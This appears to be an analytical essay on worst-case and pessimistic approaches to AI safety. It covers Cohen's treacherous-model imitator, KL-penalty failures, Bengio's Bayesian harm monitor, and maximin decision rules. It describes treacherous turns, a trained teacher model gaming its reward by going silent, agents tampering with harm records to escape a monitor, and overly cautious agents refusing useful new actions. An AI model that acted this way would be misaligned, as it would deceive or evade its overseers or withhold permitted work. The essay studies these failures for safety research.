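Cohen presented the imitator in a 2021 post as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The problem is that training selects a model for performing well, but the model may have a different goal and perform well only for a time. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) uses the term "treacherous turn" for cases where a model performs well in training and then competently pursues unintended goals after deployment, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

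Suppose a treacherous mentor-model matches the mentor's true policy for 1,000 steps and then gives a harmful action probability 1. Evidence from those 1,000 steps can't distinguish it from the true model. At the next step, the true model gives the harmful action probability 0, and the treacherous model gives every other action probability 0. Each action's minimum probability across the models is therefore 0, so the imitator is certain to ask the mentor. The mentor acts safely, which eliminates the treacherous model. If a thousand treacherous models all switched to the harmful action at that step, the same query would eliminate all of them.

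This works only if the true policy is in the plausible set at that step. Suppose there are 10 billion models with equal weights and α is 10⁻⁴. The set then holds 10,000 models, because a 10,001st would have less than a ten-thousandth of the set's combined weight. The true policy is probably not among them. If all the other models switched to the harmful action at the same step, the imitator would take it without asking. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the set would hold every model and the imitator would ask. The designers therefore have to set α below the prior weight of a policy they do not know.

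### The dispute over prior weight and queries

In the discussion under Cohen's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which the imitator has to make queries extremely often. There are N models, one of them correct, and N decisions. At each decision, one model's output differs from all the others. That output is wrong every time except once, when it is the only one that avoids a catastrophe. The imitator cannot predict when that will happen, so it has to make a query every time. The number of queries therefore grows like one over the prior weight of the correct model, and Christiano thought this weight could be less than 2^(−10¹⁴).

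Cohen agreed with the conclusion and said that his own bound was worse. But he thought the case was unrealistic, because most wrong models would fail early. If each of the first 40 observations eliminated half of the remaining wrong models, only about one in a trillion would be left. Only models able to predict well would survive, and the number of queries would then depend on how much more prior weight the treacherous models had than the correct one.

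Christiano replied that this ratio could be enormous. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, he would not be surprised if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. The ratio would then be about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, and if the number of queries grew in proportion to it, there would be far too many.

Cohen's best guess was that the intended model would be simpler than a treacherous one. A treacherous model has to predict what the mentor would do and also compute when to depart from it, so it seems to contain the intended model. Christiano answered that a part can take longer to describe than the whole. For example, a short program can generate a much longer program and then run it. He added that if the intended model were the simplest, designers could just use the simplest model that fits the data and would not need Cohen's method. Cohen replied that this was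 his main view, and that he worked on inner alignment in case it was wrong.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether treacherous models would spread out their treacherous turns to use up the mentor's time. Cohen argued that no model would gain from this, because a model that turns while the true policy is in the plausible set triggers a query and loses its influence. Wasting the mentor's time would help only the other treacherous models. Christiano argued that if designers could make a billion queries and faced a billion competent treacherous models, at least one of them should do as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allowed. Cohen replied that the imitator decides whether to query after the models have made their predictions, so it does not have to guess in advance which steps are dangerous.

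Kosoy sketched a way to ask less often when the mentor and all the models are deterministic. It assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the treacherous models together weigh at most ε. With two possible actions, the imitator acts if the models that predict one action outweigh those that predict the other by more than ε, or if no remaining model disagrees. Otherwise it asks. Treacherous models cannot have determined the choice when the margin exceeds ε. While the surviving models weigh much more than ε in total, each query eliminates about half of that weight, and after that each query eliminates at least one model. The number of queries is therefore roughly

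log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 0.01 and δ is one in a million, this is about 10,000 queries, compared with a million if the number of queries grew like 1/δ. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for deterministic mentors, but he expected ε²/δ² queries if the mentor was partly random, because a treacherous model could then shift its probabilities slightly. He also thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, in which case the method would not help.

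### Would it work with neural networks?

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term inner alignment, first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Shah pointed out that in Cohen's set-up, Bayesian updating is the training process, and the models it selects are the ones that may be treacherous. Hubinger accepted this and said he was much more excited about the research.

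He still doubted that it would apply to neural networks. Developers normally train a network by gradient descent, which adjusts one model and does not keep a ranked list of alternatives. Hubinger thought that networks trained from different random starting points would be highly correlated, so training several may not help. If all of them were treacherous in the same way, they would agree at the critical moment and the imitator would not query the demonstrator. Christiano raised a related worry that an efficient predictor would probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running ε/δ of them could multiply the computation it needs by that factor.

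Kosoy thought that random starting points or added noise might produce something like a list of the leading models. Cohen acknowledged that the problem is much harder for neural networks because they lack the error bounds his method relies on. The theorem shows how to block treacherous models if the learner can list its plausible models and the true one is among them, but developers do not yet know how to make a large neural network meet either condition.

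### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers commonly use the penalty that Coste and colleagues added, which keeps a language model close to a base policy, a model that only predicts text. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence:

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a)/b(a)]

Here π is the new policy, b is the base policy, and the divergence is in nats. If the base policy assigns probability 0 to an action, any policy that might take that action has an infinite divergence from it. So if the base policy were a trusted person's true policy, the penalty would forbid everything that person would never do.

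In practice, the base policy only approximates what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the penalty ineffective. Suppose the mentor never deletes a certain file, but the base policy gives deletion probability 0.01. The divergence from the mentor to the base policy is only about 0.01 nats, so by the usual test the base policy is an excellent imitation. A policy that always deletes the file has infinite divergence from the mentor, but its divergence from the base policy is only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which a limit of 10 nats would allow.

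The problem is worse over a long series of actions. A Bayesian base policy averages over many mentor-models, and some of them predict that the mentor will switch to completely different behaviour after some event E that has never happened. As with μ_E in the precedent theorem, evidence from before E cannot distinguish these models from ones that predict no switch. The agent can wait for E and then behave as one of the switching models predicts. Its first few actions incur a large penalty, but each one shifts the base policy's weight towards that model, so later actions incur almost none.

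Cohen and colleagues prove that after any unprecedented event, some policy gets as close as one likes to the highest reward, at a lifetime cost of roughly

K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the reward function, and E is the event. The third term is K of a number calculated from the target reward v and the probability ξ that the base policy gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. If the total is 30 bits, the agent needs a budget of only about 21 nats for its whole life, however long. This matters if the reward is flawed and the agent can get the highest rewards by doing something like seizing the keyboard in the earlier example.

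More training data hardly helps. The penalty depends only indirectly on the amount of data, through the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, which increases over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including log log log t.

Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If designers limit it to 0.01, the agent can move one percent of its probability to a reward-maximising action that the mentor would never take, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the mentor.

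### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher whose base policy was also Mixtral. A separate model scored each of the student's responses from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, rather than a penalty that a large enough reward could outweigh.

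With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, and the scoring model gave each reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of its 20 nats on its first few empty messages. After those, the base policy gave further empty messages a higher probability, so the later ones required few nats. The teacher also learned to use single line breaks instead of double ones, which fitted more rewarded turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not make every turn empty, but it used almost all of them to move toward doing so.

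Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy that stayed closer to the base model.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Roughly speaking, a policy that diverges from the base model by 10 nats can make something 22,000 times more common, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. They conclude that the new policy was probably further from real teachers than from the base model.

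Longer conversations with the same total budget did not bring the teacher back to normal. Compared with shorter conversations, silent turns were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

The experiment supports the part of the theory that says a trained agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. Silence happened to earn a good score from this particular scoring model, so the result does not show that the highest-reward policies are generally simple. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian imitator, and the experiment had only six training runs after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

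### Using the pessimistic imitator as the base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose to replace the base policy with the pessimistic imitator. Call its probabilities b_α and the mentor's true policy m. While m is in the plausible set, b_α(a) is never higher than m(a), so for every policy π

KL(π‖b_α) ≥ KL(π‖m)

Any policy within the budget is therefore at least as close to the real mentor. In the message table, b_α gives deletion probability 0 because model A does, so no policy with a finite divergence from b_α can delete the message. This version rules out any action the imitator thinks the mentor might never take, whereas ordinary KL control rules out only those it is sure the mentor would never take.

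The agent must be able to decline to act, because b_α sums to less than 1 when the models disagree. In the example it sums to 0.7, so a policy that always acts uses at least −ln 0.7, or about 0.36 nats, per step. A budget of 10 nats would run out within about 28 such steps, even if the agent behaved exactly like its mentor. If the plausible models disagreed completely, every action would use infinitely many nats, so the agent would have to ask.

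Nobody has tested this proposal on a language model, because it is unclear how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a reasonable amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important alternatives. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

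### Vetoing actions that might do harm

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that tests of an AI system before release are spot checks. He describes an alternative, a monitor that estimates the risk of each action the system is about to take and rejects the action if the risk is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a monitor could avoid underestimating the risk when it does not know which hypothesis is true.

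They compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts, one of whom is right. The highest of the experts' estimates cannot be too low, whereas an average could be if the expert who is right is in the minority. But an expert whose theory fits the evidence badly should not have a veto, so the monitor considers only plausible hypotheses, which it selects with the same α rule as the pessimistic imitator.

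Suppose three hypotheses give the following chances that an action will cause harm:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of harm | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The weighted average is 0.052, so a monitor that vetoes actions with more than a 10 percent chance of harm would allow this one if it relied on the average. With α at 0.05, h₃ counts as plausible and a worst-case monitor vetoes the action. With α at 0.2, h₃ no longer counts as plausible, the highest remaining estimate is 0.02, and the monitor allows the action.

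Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true chance of harm ≤ the maximum over h in the plausible set of P(harm given h)

This holds even if the observations depend on one another, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. A weaker version multiplies each hypothesis's estimate by its posterior weight, takes the largest product, and divides by δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If δ is 0.01 and the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.001, the monitor divides by 0.00001, so the result will often exceed 1.

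When observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the monitor can use a simpler method. It picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and estimated harm, and uses that hypothesis's estimate. In the table, the products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.04, so the monitor would use h₃'s estimate of 0.40. Because the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis, the chosen estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm after some finite number of observations. The proposition does not specify how many are enough.

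The monitor also needs information about what counts as harm, and an agent might tamper with the records. One hypothesis could predict actual harm and another recorded harm. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so a small enough α keeps both in the plausible set. If the first hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the monitor can veto the first attempt. But after a successful attempt, the evidence favours the hypothesis about recorded harm, and the protection may disappear.

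### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the monitor in a bandit game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn a point. The reward is the number of points plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the game ends. The threshold is about the average score of the best action, so the most rewarding actions are often the most dangerous. The game also ends after 25 steps or if the monitor rejects every action.

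The experiment compared four monitors over 10,000 games. Two used the most alarming hypothesis, one choosing it by the α rule and the other by the largest product. A third used the average chance of harm, and a fourth was given the true chance, which a real monitor wouldn't know.

The α monitor's results depended strongly on α. It rejected few actions when α was near 1, and the agent often died. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the monitor that used the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The monitor that used the largest product was about as cautious as the α monitor with a low α.

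These results do not show that worst-case monitoring is better than averaging. The game drew each hidden list from the distribution the agent used as its prior, so the average was the correct probability given what the agent knew. The worst case should matter more when the prior is wrong, which this experiment did not test.

The theorem's guarantee was also weak for most values of α. There are 1,024 possible lists, so the theorem guarantees at least a 1 − 1,024α chance that the monitor does not underestimate the risk. That chance is about 0.9 when α is 0.0001, and when α is 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The monitor overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But with a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, so its good overall record came from less dangerous actions.

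A limit on each action's risk also lets the total risk build up. If the monitor allows a 10 percent chance of harm at each of 25 actions, the chance of an explosion can reach 93 percent. Many deaths occurred at that setting even with the cheating monitor. To keep the risk for the whole game at 1 percent, the limit per action would have to be about 0.04 percent.

A practical monitor would have to find the most alarming plausible hypothesis for each action while the system is running. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to do this, but they note that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also leave open how to correct for the network's errors.

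### Scientist AI

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal that is trying to build such a monitor. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes its planned system, Scientist AI, as learning to understand and predict people without imitating or trying to please them, much as a psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one. According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could add to their existing models.

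The central component is a predictor. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please its users makes it choose outputs for their consequences, which can give it goals that nobody intended. LawZero therefore plans to train the predictor only to model the world accurately and never to act in it. LawZero's February 2026 white paper adds that the training data should separate factual claims from opinions, and that training should never reward the predictor for the real-world results of its answers. One part of the system would generate ideas, and a neutral estimator would check them.

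The pessimistic imitator may contain treacherous models, so it asks for help when its models disagree. LawZero instead tries to train a predictor that has no hidden goals in the first place. By July 2026, LawZero had also published a formal safety case for the claim that its predictor would have no hidden goals. The case rests on assumptions and covers only that risk, not deliberate misuse by people or occasional honest mistakes.

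An honest predictor that reported only an average could still be a poor monitor, because it would let through the action in the example with three hypotheses. To get the protection of the 2024 theorem, the monitor would also have to search for the most alarming hypothesis that is still plausible.

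## Can an agent cautious enough to be safe still be useful?

Adding a hypothesis to the set an agent considers plausible can lower an action's worst case but never raise it. Designers have a reason to make the set large, because a small one may omit a real danger. But each addition can also give the agent another reason to reject an action, and if the set is too large, every action has a terrible worst case.

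### One choice at four levels of caution

Suppose an agent manages a city's water plant. It can close the plant for inspection, run it as usual, or try a new treatment, and it has four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Close | Run as usual | New treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All is well | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The new treatment is toxic | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A leak contaminates the water whenever the plant runs | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
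| An earthquake is about to destroy the plant | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Cohen and Hutter's rule, the agent adds hypotheses from the heaviest down until their combined weight exceeds β. Its choice changes at each level of pessimism:

| β | Hypotheses in the set | Worst value, close | Worst value, run as usual | Worst value, new treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | New treatment |
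| 0.95 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | Run as usual |
| 0.98 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | Close |
| 0.995 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The earthquake hypothesis gives no reason to prefer one action to another, but under a pure minimum it makes all three options equal, like the earlier meteor hypothesis, which gave every action a value of 0. It would do this even if its weight were only one in a million, as long as it was in the set.

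A near tie can lead to a worse choice than an exact tie. If closing the plant before the earthquake would save a few tools, closing might be worth 0.001 under the earthquake hypothesis instead of 0. The agent would then close the plant to gain 0.001 in a world it considers 1 percent likely, giving up the 0.6 that the new treatment would have added in a world it considers 90 percent likely.

When every action has a worst-case value of zero, Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor instead of freezing. If real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, the agent eventually stops deferring, but Cohen and Hutter don't bound how long this takes. Until then, the mentor runs the city's water plant while the agent watches.

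### Choosing the level of caution

In the example, a β of 0.95 protects the city from a toxic treatment and still lets the plant run, but only because the toxic treatment has more weight than the leak. If the two weights were reversed, the agent would try the new treatment with β at 0.85 and close the plant with β at 0.95 or 0.98. No value of β would make it run the plant as usual. The agent ranks hypotheses by weight, so it can't include an unlikely danger that matters without also including every likelier danger, even those that don't matter.

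A designer who can't list the hypotheses can't tell which of these situations the agent is in. Choosing the fraction q in a quantilizer poses the same problem. Real performance might improve steadily as q shrinks and then collapse just past the best value, or it might stay flat over a wide range, and a setting that is ideal in one case could be disastrous in the other. The right amount of caution may also depend on the circumstances. An agent that finds an unfamiliar button connected to nuclear weapons should leave it alone if the button launches them, but press it if the button cancels a launch already under way. A comment under the informal summary of Cohen and Hutter's paper makes a similar point, that this kind of conservative agent won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances.

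One objection to infra-Bayesian maximin is that it offers very little between excessive caution and reliance on probability judgements. The rule is attractive because the agent needs to know less about probabilities. To benefit much from that, the agent must consider a wide set of hypotheses. But a wide set contains a catastrophe for almost every action, so the agent can only pick whichever action looks least catastrophic. If the designer removes the far-fetched hypotheses, the agent depends on someone's judgement of probabilities again.

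The objection is too strong for cases where the agent can put an upper limit on the chance of harm. Suppose the new treatment is worth 0.9 if it is safe and 0 if it is toxic, and running the plant as usual is worth a certain 0.6. The treatment has the higher expected value whenever its chance of being toxic is below one third. An agent that knows only that this chance is between 0 and 20 percent can therefore use the treatment without settling on a single probability, since its worst expected value is 0.72. Kosoy's reply to the meteor objection relies on limits of this kind. But the objection holds when the agent has no such limit for any of its options, and that is the case in which a designer would most like to do without probabilities.

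### Harsanyi's case against maximin

Philosophers and economists argued about this long before anyone proposed maximin for AI. The philosopher John Rawls held that people choosing their society's institutions without knowing their own place in it would use maximin, and so judge each society by the condition of its worst-off member. Harsanyi (1975) criticised this view in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. According to Harsanyi, most theorists had favoured maximin or something like it from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, then gradually realised that such rules often recommend unacceptable choices. By 1975 the dominant view was that a rational person maximises expected utility.

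In Harsanyi's main example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job in the city and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, which is worse than having a poor job. Maximin therefore requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

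Harsanyi attributed this problem to maximin's lack of continuity, meaning that a tiny change in probability can reverse its decision. Suppose the Chicago job, which requires a flight, is worth 1, the New York job 0.3 and death 0. If the chance of a crash is exactly zero, the worst case for Chicago is 1, so maximin selects Chicago. If the chance is one in a billion, the worst case for Chicago is 0, so maximin selects New York. Raising the chance further has no effect on the decision.

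Worst-case agents proposed for alignment mostly avoid this version of the problem, because they judge an action by its lowest expected value across plausible hypotheses rather than by its worst possible outcome. If every plausible hypothesis puts the chance of a crash at one in a million or less, the Chicago job has a pessimistic value of at least 0.999999, and the agent takes the flight.

But the discontinuity returns when the agent decides which hypotheses are plausible. Suppose that β is 0.99 and that, under one hypothesis, the plane has a faulty engine and a 90 percent chance of crashing. At a weight of 0.9 percent, this hypothesis is outside the set and has no effect. When its weight reaches 1 percent, it enters the set. The pessimistic value of the Chicago job then falls to 0.1 and the agent stays in New York, even though the job's expected value has hardly changed.

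Harsanyi agreed with Rawls that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he thought this happened only where maximising expected utility would do about as well. Where the two rules differed sharply, he thought maximising expected utility was the sensible choice. His everyday examples support this because people have long experience of flights, bridges and streets and can estimate the risks well. The examples are weaker evidence about an agent whose estimates are badly wrong.

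Heger's 1994 worst-case learner behaves like the person who turns down the Chicago job. In 2003, Gaskett found experimentally that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter take this finding from a 2015 review by García and Fernández. Gaskett also tried a milder version, in which the learner assumes that at each future step it will take the worst available action with some fixed probability and the best one otherwise. If that probability is 0.1, and the best next action is worth 0.9 and the worst 0, the learner values the situation at 0.81, while a fully pessimistic learner would value it at 0.

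### Patterns that people miss

In the informal summary of his work with Hutter, Cohen writes that he does not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety. He expects a more pessimistic agent to be less likely to outperform a human mentor, though he has not tried to prove this. He says that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become particularly superhuman.

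The performance theorem guarantees only that the agent eventually matches its mentor, and an agent that did no better would have little advantage over an imitator. According to Cohen and Hutter, the only stronger performance result for such general environments is asymptotic optimality, which means that the agent eventually acts as well as possible. Another of their papers shows that an asymptotically optimal agent cannot be safe, because it would have to keep exploring.

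Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent would surpass people. An agent with no pessimism acts on its single most probable hypothesis, and they expect it to outperform people on most tasks because people do not seem to act optimally. Unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism rises, a somewhat pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a person.

Cohen and Hutter suggest a way to estimate how much better than people such an agent could do. Roughly, an agent with β at 0.99 should act on any general pattern in its observations that is more than 99 percent likely to be real. Its advantage then depends on how often people fail to notice or use patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain. Cohen and Hutter think, with some hesitation, that this happens very often.

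But a β of 0.99 may be far lower than the precedent theorem requires. In the earlier example, limiting the chance of failure to 1 percent required a β of about 0.999999995. Whether Cohen and Hutter's argument still holds at that level depends on the kind of pattern. Suppose each observation is twice as likely if a pattern is real as it would be by coincidence. Starting from even odds, the agent needs 7 observations to be 99 percent sure and 28 to be 99.9999995 percent sure. So for a pattern that keeps appearing, the extremely pessimistic agent needs only four times as much evidence as one with a β of 0.99.

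More evidence doesn't make an extremely pessimistic agent more willing to take an action that nobody has tried, because a hypothesis like μ_E, which predicts disaster once the action happens, keeps the same weight relative to the truth until then. Such an agent might therefore be much better than people at familiar work, such as predicting demand for water or spotting a failing pump, and still refuse nearly every new method. Much of what people want from advanced AI, including new medicines and technologies, depends on new methods.

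### An infra-Bayesian agent in a risky bandit

Aryal and colleagues measured both the benefit and the drawback of worst-case choice in a small simulation from May 2026. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know at first which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 from the agent's reward.

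The published regrets are consistent with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 steps. Under those assumptions, the dangerous arm's average reward is 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm's. In a safe world, the worse arm averages 0.4 less than the better one. Pulling the dangerous arm lowers the agent's average reward, but the arm is not a trap that does permanent harm, because the agent can carry on after a catastrophe.

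The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, but uses ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that assign a definite probability to the world being risky. A greedy Bayesian agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, while one that uses Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts on it. Risky worlds made up 99 percent of the mostly risky setting and 1 percent of the mostly safe setting.

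| Setting | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly risky | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| Mostly risky | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| Mostly risky | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
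| Mostly safe | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| Mostly safe | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Mostly safe | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior, without being told how common risky worlds were. The Bayesian agents with the wrong prior kept pulling the dangerous arm, usually until a catastrophe revealed the danger.

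In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. This corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 of 100 pulls. The agent learned which arm gave higher rewards and then avoided it, because that arm would be the dangerous one in a risky world. In a typical run, it collected a total reward of about 30 when it could have collected 70. Risky worlds were too rare in this setting for the caution to reduce average regret. The greedy agent loses roughly 600 in a risky world and very little in a safe one, an average of about 7 per run, compared with about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

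The choice of priors makes the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage look larger than it would be against most Bayesian agents. By the figures above, a greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives more reward avoids that arm if it thinks the chance of a risky world is above 4 percent. An agent that started with even odds would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one. The failures came from a prior of 1 percent when the true figure was 99 percent. The experiment also tested only wrong priors, because every agent's hypotheses included the true world. Infra-Bayesianism mainly addresses cases where the true hypothesis is missing.

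In another test, Aryal and colleagues told the agent only that arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, by a process unknown to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4 per step. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, when the true probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that always pulled arm 1 could regret as much as 0.5 per step, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

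Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose arm 2, as the infra-Bayesian agent does.

The infra-Bayesian agent never switches arms in this test, whatever it sees. If it stayed on arm 2, which paid off 40 percent of the time, while arm 1 paid off 70 percent of the time, it would give up about 300 in reward over 1,000 steps. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its payoff as soon as the agent chose it. But if nobody is manipulating the arms, the agent fails to learn something obvious. It could learn this if it also gave separate weight to a more precise hypothesis, such as that the probabilities never change.

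Aryal and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept. It handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Its regret still grows in proportion to time. The results support the limited conclusion that worst-case choice protects an agent from a badly overconfident prior but can make it perform much worse when the danger is absent.

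### Other rules for the same choice

Rawls rejected the most obvious alternative to maximin, which is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. Hubin (1980) agrees that this method fails, because it leads to contradictions. For example, suppose someone knows only that a cube's sides are at most 2 metres long. The chance that the sides are under 1 metre is one half if all lengths are equally likely, but one eighth if all volumes are. But Hubin points out that this failure does not make maximin reasonable, because there are other rules for choosing under ignorance.

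The table shows several rules applied to the water plant with all four hypotheses in the set. Lower is better for regret, and higher is better for the rest.

| Rule | Close | Run as usual | New treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Largest regret | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Run as usual |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | New treatment |
| Worst change from running as usual | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | Run as usual |
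| Expected value | 0.297 | 0.584 | 0.812 | New treatment |

Minimax regret ignores the earthquake, because every action is then worth 0 and so has no regret. It also gives a moderate answer without using the weights. However, it gives unlikely good outcomes as much influence as unlikely bad ones. Suppose the agent adds a hypothesis under which the new treatment is worth 1, running as usual 0.2 and closing 0.3. The largest regret of running as usual rises to 0.8, and the agent chooses the new treatment, which might be toxic. The rule would not have helped much in the risky bandit either. Pulling the arm that is better in safe worlds risks a regret of 9.6 per step and pulling the other risks 0.4, so the agent would still almost always pull the worse arm in safe worlds.

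The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 to score each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results:

score = a · (best value) + (1 − a) · (worst value)

Gaskett's milder learner applied the same formula to its own future actions. When a is 0, the formula is maximin, and a larger a makes the agent more optimistic. In the water plant, every option has a worst value of 0, so the agent picks the new treatment for any a above 0. The earthquake hypothesis therefore removes all caution from the decision, even though it looks like a reason for caution. Ellsberg's mixture of expected value and worst case has the same weakness, because only the expected value affects the choice when all the worst cases are equal.

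Rawls's way of breaking ties does better here. As Harsanyi describes it, if two societies are equally good for their worst-off members, one compares the second worst-off, and so on. An agent could likewise break ties between actions by comparing their values under the second-worst hypothesis for each. Closing the plant has a second-lowest value of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for running it and 0 for the new treatment, so the agent closes the plant, as it did before it considered the earthquake. This works only for exact ties. If the new treatment were worth 0.001 in the earthquake and 0.002 if toxic, its worst case would be 0.001 and the agent would choose it.

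The remaining option in the table is a trusted baseline. The agent compares each action with a familiar policy under the same hypothesis, then chooses the action whose worst change is best. The earthquake no longer affects the choice, because the outcome would be ruined under the baseline too. But, as with the reference points in Lavaland, the agent leaves the baseline only for something at least as good under every hypothesis, so with a large set of hypotheses it will rarely improve on what people already do. It also keeps any fault in the baseline, so if the leak is real, the agent goes on contaminating the water.

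### Whether to average over values instead

When the hypotheses concern human values, an agent that maximizes the minimum can also sacrifice a lot of one value for a small gain in another. Harsanyi raised this problem for societies that judge outcomes by how their worst-off member fares. Suppose such a society has spare resources that it cannot divide. It could teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or give a severely disabled person training that would help them only slightly. It must choose the training, however small the benefit and however great the other person's loss. An agent that takes the minimum over utility functions gives the same absolute priority to whichever function scores lowest.

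In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong argues that designers should average over utility functions. Taking the minimum instead is one proposed defence against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises it. Armstrong considers variables that might each be necessary for anything to have value, such as the existence of conscious minds.

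For example, suppose there are 1,000 such conditions and exactly one is necessary, but the agent doesn't know which. The world is worth 100 if the necessary condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. One condition has failed. The chance that it was the necessary one is 1 in 1,000, so the world's expected value is still 99.9, but its worst-case value is 0.

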